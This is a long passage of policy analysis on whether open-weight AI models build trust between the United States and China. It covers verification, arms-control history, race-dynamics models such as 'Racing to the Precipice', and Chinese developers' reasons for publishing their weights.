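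Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about the more likely situation in which nobody is sure that AI will give one state such an advantage. A rival then needs only enough confidence to think that waiting is safer than attacking. If A would attack when its trust fell below 42%, even the rise from 40% to 43% would matter. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested the general theory, Kydd's model, in a laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. But people in a laboratory risk much less than governments do, so the experiment can't show how large the effects would be between nuclear powers.

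Small, reciprocated steps may achieve more than one large gesture. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that openness works particularly well when the parties increase it gradually in response to each other, and that full openness is rarely necessary. Two states could begin by exchanging test results, then tell each other about dangerous faults, and only later share more sensitive information. Either could stop if the other didn't respond. But a state that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them if its rival gives nothing in return.

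### Loke and Casper's proposal

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are "unusually promising" as a subject for cooperation between the United States and China. They argue that researchers anywhere can test a published model against an agreed standard, so neither side needs "blind trust" or special equipment to connect it with the other.

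Suppose the two countries agree that nobody should publish a model that can complete more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks after a certain amount of fine-tuning. An American company publishes a model and reports a score of 12. A laboratory in Shanghai downloads the file, confirms the hash, fine-tunes the model in the agreed way and gets 13. The laboratory can do all this without asking the company for anything or sending Chinese inspectors into its offices. With a closed model, the laboratory would depend on the company at every step.

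This only works if both countries want such a standard, and Loke and Casper think the two countries' interests overlap enough. Both governments promote open models for economic growth, but they also have reason to fear what criminals could do with them. A serious incident could turn the public in either country against open models. Neither government can deal with the problem alone, because model files cross borders easily. China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies' models make up 41% of downloads from it.

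China and the United States have both begun to examine open models. The Cyberspace Administration of China has urged developers to look harder for security flaws, and a leading think tank linked to the Chinese government tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models, including DeepSeek's.

Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group rather than a treaty. Policy and technical experts from both countries would meet regularly, with advice from the leading developers, to compare their main concerns and the methods that work best. If this went well, the group could help write shared standards for high-risk open models and settle misunderstandings about them. Later it might also discuss limits on dangerous abilities in closed models.

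The American or Chinese government might misuse negotiations over AI safety standards. China values open models partly because they reduce the effect of American chip controls, and some US officials worry about China's lead in open models. An American negotiator might therefore propose a safety standard designed to exclude the best Chinese models. Open weights make this easier to detect, since China could run the same test on American models, but the two governments could still disagree about which test to use.

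One weakness, which the proposal doesn't address, is that outsiders can check a model only after its developer has published it. If the laboratory in Shanghai had found a score of 40, the American company could have apologised and changed its next model, but it couldn't have recalled this one. The standard could still deter dangerous releases by developers who expect to release more models and care about their reputation or market access. But to stop a dangerous release beforehand, a state would need access to its rival's unpublished models or would have to trust its rival's test results.

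### Why inspectors may see too much

Access to unpublished models runs into a problem that has blocked many arms agreements. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why states rarely agree to limit arms, even though limits could spare both sides the great cost of an arms race. A state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they like, and with enough monitoring, the other side doesn't need to trust it.

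They explain that inspectors also learn other things. An inspector who enters a military base to confirm that it has no banned missiles also learns how thick the walls are and where the guards stand. The inspecting state might then prefer attacking the base to keeping the agreement. A deal therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspected state becomes unsafe.

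Leaving out the discount on future rewards, their condition for preventing secret cheating is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the reward the state would lose if the deal ended. G is how much better off it would be with the new weapon than if it were caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss, since the state loses its reward if the other side catches it or if it succeeds and everyone sees the weapon. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

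If λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 2, the temptation is 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6 and the expected loss is 2 + 8τ, so the other side needs at least a 50% chance of detecting an attempt. If inspections could reach 70% before they revealed too much, the two states could agree on any level from 50% to 70%. If inspections revealed too much at 40%, the states could not agree on any level.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, and this failure contributed to the war of 2003. Between the two world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited the building of large warships, because spies could count them without inspections.

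The severity of the conflict between transparency and security depends on what other secrets are kept with the thing being inspected. Published weights contain the model itself and few other secrets, and a rival can test them without entering a data centre, meeting the engineers or seeing the training data. Since everyone already has the model, the developer's country loses nothing more when the rival tests it. This is why Loke and Casper's proposal avoids the conflict. The country may have lost something when the developer published the weights, because the rival can now use the model as well as test it, but the developer accepted that loss for its own reasons.

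It is unusually hard for a state to let a rival inspect an unpublished model without giving the model away. An inspector can examine a missile without taking it, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the complete model. More limited access, such as letting the rival send the model questions, protects the weights but reveals less, and the rival can't be sure which model is answering.

Engineers are working on ways for states to verify more about AI development while keeping sensitive details private. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes devices in data centres that could prove that a training run met agreed requirements without revealing details such as the model's size or scores. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might still take several years to develop.

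### A stronger model kept secret

The most serious objection to both kinds of reassurance is that a state can publish one model and hide another. It could release a helpful assistant and train a better model for its army. The release would then be an easy way to look peaceful, and rivals who tested the assistant would learn nothing about the army's model.

Secret models exist. One of the OpenAI models behind the July attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, and companies routinely test models for weeks or months before announcing them. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* says neither the United States nor China is likely to give up using AI for purposes such as attacking an enemy's computers.

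Patell and Guest explain that a rival needs to be sure that the models it knows about don't threaten it, and that there are no other powerful models it doesn't know about. Open weights help only partly with the first. Suppose state B trains its published model to refuse requests to attack another country's power grid. Its rival, state A, can confirm the refusals, but B's army can remove them from its own copy, as anyone else can. A therefore knows how the public version behaves, but B's version could be different by the next day.

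A published model gives state A a reasonable basis for estimating state B's abilities, but it doesn't establish their upper limit, which is what A fears. A can see what B's engineers can build at a minimum, and roughly how efficiently. If the same companies supply B's army, the secret model may be only a few months ahead of the public one, much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models have usually been similar to their next releases.

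### Looking for hidden models

A could look for the secret model by other means. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether states are respecting limits on AI research, and treats covert projects as a separate target from organisations a state has declared. Most of this work depends on finding people, chips, buildings and electricity, and does not use published weights.

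Training a leading model takes a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 accelerators draw about 130 megawatts. A rival could look for that much power use on the grid, look for heat in satellite images, recruit spies or listen to whistleblowers. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply similar amounts of electricity, so a determined state might power a hidden data centre without using the grid. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year, so after three years the same computing power would need only about 32 megawatts (130 ÷ 1.6³).

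Developers may spread training over many small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies as a growing problem for inspectors. It suggests combining methods, including inspecting suspicious buildings and using records from the companies that supply data centres. A very scattered project would need many people, any of whom might reveal it.

Cold War treaties offer a model for this kind of search. In several of them, each side agreed not to interfere with the other's remote sensors, including satellites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows that wording and would have the United States and China each run its own verification effort. It notes that intelligence from member states helped the International Atomic Energy Agency investigate uranium enrichment that Iran hadn't declared.

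These methods are designed mainly to find large training projects, and open release makes smaller secret projects possible. Suppose B's army downloads Kimi K3 and fine-tunes it for cyberattacks. It doesn't need 100,000 accelerators, because a company has already done the original training. Running the fine-tuned model on 20 accelerators at the same 1.3 kilowatts each takes about 26 kilowatts, far too little for a rival to notice on a national grid. Fine-tuning takes more power, but far less than the original training. A search for hidden data centres could therefore miss many dangerous variants of a public model. Still, A knows which model B's army started from and can prepare defences against it, which it couldn't do if B had secretly trained its own model from scratch.

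### Does AI fit arms control at all?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI. They argue that arms control depends on counting weapons and capping their number, but the same AI model can draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory." They believe that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would force American companies to comply. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and tools and to advance as fast as it can. They say that Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing the inventory argument, and that they edited it.

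Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) favour cooperation, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* they agree that AI "escapes easy counting" and doubt that states would accept the monitoring a strict agreement would need. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a dilemma with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. States may want to limit the military uses but don't want to lose the civilian ones. Models that find software flaws are one example.

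*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to show what AI verification lacks. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two had different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile emitted. Experts on both sides could agree on what the measurement meant. Nobody has an equally reliable way to look inside a model and determine that it will never do something harmful.

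The argument about inventory is strongest for secret models and for how any model is used. It doesn't apply to the capabilities of a model with published weights, because a rival can obtain that exact model and measure what it can do, even if it can't tell what someone will use it for. The objection that China would cheat is also weaker for published models. If a Chinese developer published a model that broke a shared standard, American testers could discover this without relying on Chinese courts or inspectors, though they would still need some way to get the developer to act on the finding.

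History doesn't support rejecting arms control altogether. Dodge and Hochberg emphasise German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of later agreements. Coe and Vaynman also find that most attempts at arms control fail, but that states did agree to inspections in the rare cases where they thought inspectors would learn little beyond whether they were complying. If that is the right test, open models are among the better candidates for an agreement and secret military models among the worst.

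### Shared standards as a first step

The objection about hidden models is much weaker if the aim is modest. Suppose China and the United States agree that no developer should publish a model that gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Both may still have secret military models, and signing won't make either trust the other more. But both would benefit because terrorists would find it harder to get such a model, and the military models wouldn't undermine this as long as they stayed secret.

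Even a modest standard could involve secrets, though. To agree on which hacking tasks are dangerous, American and Chinese experts would have to discuss what makes an attack succeed, and their intelligence agencies may not want to reveal what they know. A biology test could reveal the dangerous details it was meant to keep out of models. The group could begin with flaws that are already public, like those used to test K3 on ExploitBench, or each side could write its own tests and share only the results.

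Supporters of cooperation disagree about whether to aim for standards. Loke and Casper hope to move from exchanging methods to common standards. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and making them safer, without bargaining or aiming even for shared norms. Each country would then adopt, for its own reasons, whatever it found useful. They consider the security of open models a suitable topic but warn the United States against pressing China to restrict them, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They would put off limits on releases until a gradual process had built up some trust.

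MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about where to start, since Chinese officials could easily misread an early demand for standards as an attack on K3. But if the talks never get further, a developer who ignores good advice faces no consequences. A standard would at least give each side something definite to test.

Diplomats use confidence-building measures to reduce misunderstandings between states without limiting their weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives Cold War examples such as direct telephone lines for use in a crisis and invitations to watch military exercises. An observer at an exercise sees only the troops the host chooses to show, but can still leave less worried that the exercise is the start of an invasion. Similarly, a government might test a published model, find it less dangerous than news reports claimed, and have less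 reason for alarm.

To compare results, both governments also need people with the authority and skill to run the tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single US institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models, and that China lacks a frontier-risk evaluator with clear powers. Such institutions can practise on open models. An American and a Chinese team could both run the same 100 tasks on K3 and on gpt-oss. If one team completed 32 and the other 24, they could exchange prompts and tools until they found the reason, without either government revealing a model it wanted to keep secret.

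## Whether open release slows or speeds a race between states

Two countries that compare tests of each other's published models may still race to build the next ones. Each fears what the other could do with a large lead, and each may skip safety work to avoid falling behind. Some physicists faced a similar problem in the 1940s and concluded that secrecy made it worse. They reasoned that if a lead can't last, a country gives up little by sharing what it knows, and its rivals lose a reason to race. The main objection is that a country with a lead has time to be careful, and sharing shortens that time.

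### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the secret American and British atomic project in 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark. The next year he urged President Roosevelt to discuss control of the bomb with America's allies before anyone had built one. Bohr published parts of his wartime memoranda and explained his reasoning in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

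He thought that the "fear of being left behind" had driven several countries to study atomic weapons in secret. He also expected the methods to become simpler, until any large industrial country could build such weapons. The first country would then lose its advantage, and the danger to everyone would remain. He wanted the leading country to offer openness early, because an offer made when the weapons were nearly ready would look like coercion.

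Five consultants to the US State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer, reached a similar view in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The report assumes that the American monopoly can't last and predicts a profound change in the American position within 5 to 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb only three years after the report. The report also calls secrecy about national programmes "a constant source of fear, incitement and friction."

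The same argument can be made about AI. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, so a developer that withholds its weights doesn't keep similar abilities from others for long. On this view, a developer gives up little by publishing its weights, and its rivals have one less thing to fear.

But a lead in AI can last even if no single secret does. If competitors copy each of a company's discoveries within four months, but the company keeps making new ones at the same rate, it will stay four months ahead. The atomic bomb was different because a country either had one or didn't, and the Soviet test ended the American monopoly for good.

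The history of the bomb also shows that knowledge can spread much further than weapons. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), about 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains that most of the others weighed the costs and benefits and decided against it. Bohr was right that secrecy wouldn't preserve the American lead, but that doesn't mean every country will end up with the most dangerous version of a technology.

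### What the 1946 report proposed to share

The consultants didn't want the United States to publish its bomb designs. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to take over the dangerous work. No country would legally own atomic weapons, the materials for them, or the plants that made those materials. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once that it was preparing for war and would have time to respond.

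The plan would release information in stages. The United Nations commission negotiating it would first get the theory needed to judge whether control could work. The authority would learn how to find and process uranium when it took over the raw materials, its first job. Information about the weapons themselves could wait until the authority began its own weapons research, possibly years later.

A committee of seven Manhattan Project scientists had already sorted the secrets into those to publish at once, those to publish eventually, and those to withhold unless there was effective international control. The consultants estimated that the early talks would need some facts from the first group and about a third of those in the second.

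They admitted that a country acting in bad faith could use these early disclosures to build a bomb perhaps a year or so sooner. They accepted the risk because that country would still need materials, factories and years of work. Meanwhile, the United States would keep its own plants until later in the process, so it would still be ahead if the plan collapsed.

Published weights offer much less protection of this kind. A government that read a paper on nuclear physics still had to build the factories, while a government that downloads Kimi K3 has a working model and needs only about 20 accelerators to run it. But the weights don't reveal how Moonshot trained the model, so the finished product is public while much of the knowledge behind it stays private. This is nearly the reverse of what the consultants proposed. A closer AI equivalent of their plan would be international ownership of the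 data centres that train the most powerful models, with the science published in stages.

Bohr's proposal also went further than publishing selected models would. He wanted openness to be mutual and to include military preparations, with every major technical enterprise open to international control. *Bohr Sees a Second Chance and Ups* quotes Oppenheimer recalling in 1964 that, for Bohr, anything that might threaten the world's security "would have to be open to the world." A country that publishes a coding assistant but hides its army's models would fall short of this proposal, because military work is what Bohr most wanted opened.

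The United Nations had likewise combined openness with control. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* lists the four goals the UN gave its atomic energy commission in January 1946: exchanging basic science, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons and setting up inspections. The Soviet Union vetoed a version of the consultants' plan, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

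Better evidence comes from the 1980s. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, with helping to end the nuclear arms race. Between 1986 and 1989 Velikhov helped open Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to outside scrutiny, including monitoring inside the country. This supports Bohr's belief that openness can calm a race. But letting foreigners examine weapons programmes, as the Soviet Union did, is different from giving them the weapons.

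### Sharing in return for restraint

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries with nuclear weapons help others with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for a promise not to build bombs. In a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to study whether a similar bargain could prevent an AI race. The leading country would share some of its discoveries, and the country behind would stay out of the most dangerous research.

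Paying a rival country to stay out of the race might not work. Once the leader was far enough ahead, the rival could no longer threaten to catch up, so the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The rival would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough to start racing again if the leader stops paying, so both have a reason to cooperate. When the rewards for being first are high, the deal works only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large.

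A developer that publishes its weights can no longer offer them in exchange for a rival's restraint, because the rival can download them either way. A government could still trade things that remain private, such as training methods.

### How a lead can buy time for safety

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness could make a race more dangerous by narrowing the gap between competitors. He imagines a team that needs six months to design and test controls after the rest of its AI system works. A team with a year's lead could stop to do this, but a less careful rival would probably overtake a team with only a month's lead. Similarly, if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a team with a comfortable lead could use it and stay ahead.

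Openness narrows leads because competitors who share algorithms and code differ mainly in their computing power and data. It also lets more competitors get close to the frontier, which makes it harder for all of them to agree to slow down.

Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing code and research ideas as soon as practicable. The effect of publishing weights depends on who publishes them. Suppose developer A is four months ahead of B and 12 months ahead of C, and needs six months for safety work. If B publishes its best model, C can use a model that is only four months behind A's. But A's lead over B hasn't changed, and it was already too short for A to pause safely. If A publishes its best model, both rivals have it immediately. In either case, C doesn't necessarily learn how to build the next model.

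Open releases in 2026 have mostly been like B's, since the most capable models are closed. They have brought more competitors close to the leaders without removing the leaders' advantage. The added competition could still matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

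Bostrom also sees ways openness could help. Outside researchers may be less inclined than a company's own staff to believe that its system is safe. And if competitors expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race, they have less reason to put speed before safety.

That last benefit requires a commitment that is hard to reverse. Bostrom thinks openness has smaller drawbacks in the early stages, because the information will probably have spread anyway by the time AI becomes very powerful. A developer could therefore publish now and stop later. But if its rivals know that it can stop, as Meta did with Muse Spark, they can't count on sharing the benefits.

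Some kinds of openness avoid much of this problem. Bostrom considers sharing safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and generally welcomes openness about a project's goals. Gardels, in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, describes a "no-surprise rule" proposed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, under which the United States and China would each tell the other before training something completely new at the frontier. Neither would have to publish the model, but each would have to believe that the other was reporting everything.

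### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

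The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 point for winning safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

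s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If everyone knows every team's capability, only the gap between the two best teams, Δ, matters. The leader chooses safety of Δ/e, again up to 1, so a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 give safety of 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected 0.3 points. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), also 0.3 points, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its own safety and win.

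The table uses the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with μ = 2 to give the probability of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous here because two teams that know they are level can each see that a small cut to safety would win, while teams that don't know how close they are can't tell whether a cut would decide the race. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own, though it is safest if no team knows any.

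### Whether the model fits published weights

Published weights probably don't affect a race mainly through the information they give rivals. Rivals can already learn a lot about a hosted model by sending it questions, as American and British testers did with K3 before its release. The weights let rivals test the model more thoroughly but don't reveal what its maker is keeping secret.

The effects on the gap and on enmity may be more important. Suppose a leading state has a gap of 0.4 over its rival and enmity is 1, so it chooses safety of 0.4. If publishing its best model halves the gap to 0.2, its safety falls to 0.2. To bring safety back to 0.4, the release would also have to halve enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology to reduce enmity, and they warn that secrecy can hinder trust. But a release is probably a weak signal of peaceful intentions, so it seems unlikely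 to halve enmity. When a developer that is already behind publishes its model, the leader's gap and the rivals' enmity may both stay about the same.

States in the model also cannot stop racing. Each state chooses its level of safety once, and the first to finish wins the prize. Stafford and Trager criticise this kind of model because real competition continues for an unknown length of time, so states can respond to each other and punish broken agreements.

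Information can be more helpful when companies are able to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies profit from better technology, but each advance also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt all of them. If the risk is high enough compared with the profits, each company wants to stop as long as its rivals stop too. When they can't reliably see what the others are doing, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will stop first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make it harder for competitors to keep to a slower pace.

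Information about rivals may be dangerous when states can only race and useful when they are looking for a way to stop. But a state that has agreed to pause most needs to know whether its rival is training a new model, and it can't learn that by examining the published weights of an old one.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in an experimental race were drawn to unsafe choices. Risky moves brought faster progress but built up a risk to that player alone. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know how long they had. If governments behave the same way, a free model might make a country that is behind less desperate. But a disaster with very powerful AI, unlike the risks in the experiment, could also hurt people who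 had taken no part in the race.

Bringing a rival closer could also speed up the race. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reviews studies of research races with several stages, in which companies are most willing to increase their efforts when they are close together. Open weights help a country more with using AI than with building the next model, so they may reassure it about daily use but leave it just as worried about the frontier.

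### Competing to have a model adopted

Once several good models are free to download, their makers compete to have other people build on them. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models lead American ones in both monthly and overall downloads from Hugging Face, with a 41% share for the past year. It also reports that people have made more than 200,000 modified versions of models in Alibaba's Qwen family.

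These figures show which models developers like to experiment with, but Just Security cautions that downloads don't translate directly into products, revenue or business use.

In 2024, NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, judged in *Geopolitical Considerations* that many American open models were then more advanced than most closed models made in other countries. It expected the spread of American open models to help the United States set international norms for AI. It also warned that rivals could use these models for military purposes and so avoid some of the effect of American chip controls, though it considered the added military risk unknown. Chinese laboratories had already used the design of Meta's Llama 2 to train their own models, but NTIA couldn't say how much American models had helped them.

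Competition for adoption may be less dangerous than a race to build the most powerful system, because more than one side can do well. A government can use Qwen to translate documents and gpt-oss to write software, so the maker of the second most popular model still has users. NTIA also suggested that countries with access to good open models might not want to pay to develop their own. That would leave fewer competitors, which usually makes the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model.

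Developers who compete for users have to keep improving their models, and they have a reason to publish before a rival does. This could lead them to cut back on safety testing. Few Chinese releases have included safety results at launch, which is consistent with that, though companies might neglect such tests even without rivals.

Governments may also see a separate race to get their countries' models adopted. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, for the research organisation RAND, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) call for more American support for open models to counter the influence China hopes to gain from its own. If both governments think this way, each popular release from one country gives the other a reason to respond.

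### Influence and dependence in other countries

Many countries will use models from the United States or China because they can't afford to train their own. Gardels reports that Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who has worked for both Google and Baidu, says African countries use DeepSeek and other Chinese models far more widely than American ones. Ng also thinks the temporary suspension of Fable 5 made many governments more anxious to secure AI that nobody can take away.

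If a health ministry builds a patient advice service on a Chinese open model, Beijing can't turn the service off. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing the next version, but that would affect every other country too. It would have trouble withholding the new version from the ministry alone, because anyone who downloaded the weights could pass on a copy. The United States was able to aim the Fable order at foreigners because the model ran as a service.

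The ministry still depends on the Chinese developer for improvements and corrections. It could keep using the old model, but newer ones would soon be much better. It could also switch to an American model, but it would have to test the service again, rewrite the instructions and repeat any fine-tuning. Keeping its own test questions and training examples would make this easier, because it can reuse them with any model. The work involved in switching gives the developer some influence, but less than if it could cut off the service overnight.

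A model's answers can influence people too. Ng gives the example that an answer about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 will reflect the values of the country that made the model. The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee told Gardels that models everywhere will carry local limits on speech, including Western sensitivities about race and gender and Islamic rules against blasphemy. Patients asking the ministry's service about medicine may never come across such limits, but schools using the same model for history lessons probably would.

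Ng also worries that if companies around the world build their products on Chinese models, the United States will have less say in how the technology develops. Other developers may have to copy the formats and tools those products rely on, even though no government requires it. Open weights make this easier to resist, since anyone can write software that connects the model to a different system, but most companies will use whatever already works.

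Reliance on another country's models can create some shared interests. A ministry that relies on Chinese models wants their developers to keep publishing safe ones, and the developers want to keep their users. If someone found a backdoor in one model, customers in many countries might abandon the whole model family. That risk gives the developers a reason to be careful and their government a reason not to interfere.

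Open-weight release gives rival states only a weak reason to avoid conflict. If the United States and China stopped trading, American companies that use Chinese models would keep their copies and lose only the later versions. A country that relies on another for fuel or machine parts can run short within weeks, so it has more to lose from a conflict. Because nobody can take a downloaded model away, the countries that use it are safer from pressure, but they have less reason to stay on good terms with the country that made it.

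## How the United States and China have treated open models

American and Chinese officials have been able to download each other's open models for years, and since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some of those models have been close to the frontier. If this access builds trust between governments, signs of it should have appeared by now. One government might lift a restriction after testing the other country's model, or treat open models more favourably than closed ones because it can inspect them. The two might also mention open models when they agree to cooperate. Little of this happened in 2025 and 2026. Many American businesses started using Chinese open models, but the US government removed DeepSeek's models from its computers and talked to China mostly about other things.

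### Why Chinese companies publish their models

Chinese developers had reasons to publish their models that were unrelated to reassuring the United States, such as a shortage of computing power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites a GitHub document according to which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

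A company with few accelerators has to divide them between training its next model and serving customers. Suppose it has 10,000 accelerators and would need 6,000 of them to serve its customers. If it publishes the weights and other hosts handle two-thirds of the requests, it frees 4,000 accelerators for training. It loses much of the revenue from those requests, though it can recover some through a licence like Kimi K3's. Outside developers also adapt and improve the model at their own expense.

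Open release helps Chinese chipmakers too. Most AI software runs on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes it hard for customers to switch to another brand. Once a popular model's weights are public, any chipmaker can adapt its software to that model. A developer could give the weights privately to a large company such as Huawei, but publishing them also makes them available to smaller chipmakers and their customers. Open release doesn't make the chips faster or more plentiful. Liang reportedly said that matching one Nvidia chip takes four of Huawei's, and that production capacity is still limited.

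American chip controls therefore give Chinese companies part of their reason for publishing the models that now worry Washington.

The Chinese government also wants influence in developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier, but the new organisation mainly offers access to models instead of money. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries receiving these models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. He is not stating government policy, but an American official who read his article would be more likely to see open release as a bid for influence than as goodwill.

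Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept its main model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, who directs its product strategy, said in a 2025 interview that a company can become famous by publishing a model and earn money from it later. He also said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API."

Li's remark is some of the best evidence that open weights can make up for a lack of trust. An American company that wouldn't send its data to Z.ai's servers may be willing to run Z.ai's model on its own servers. It doesn't have to trust Z.ai more to do this, because it depends less on Z.ai's honesty. But Li was talking about customers, whose worries are narrower than a government's.

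Not every Chinese company releases all its models openly. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells its large Qwen 3 Max model only through an API. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue. If the Chinese government were using open models to signal its intentions to the United States, it would probably not leave release decisions to disputes within companies.

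### Xi's speech and the case for control

Once weights are published, neither the developer nor a regulator can track the copies, which may seem at odds with the Chinese government's desire for control. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised this concern in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, but he also described open weights as infrastructure with "implications for sovereignty." A Chinese ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run a model offline on secret data. A closed Chinese model would also keep the data in China, but its owner could cut off the service. Chinese officials therefore have the same reason to want downloadable models as the governments that became anxious when Fable 5 went offline.

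Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China wants both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them, although some observers took the speech as a decision to support open weights whatever the risks. The second of Xi's four points about AI called for "security and controllability," and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed.

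He reasons that the Chinese government could have blocked the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials must have found the risk acceptable. He doubts that they worry much about dissidents using open models. Chinese platforms check users' identities and monitor what they post, and developers train some political restrictions into the models. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to change officials' minds.

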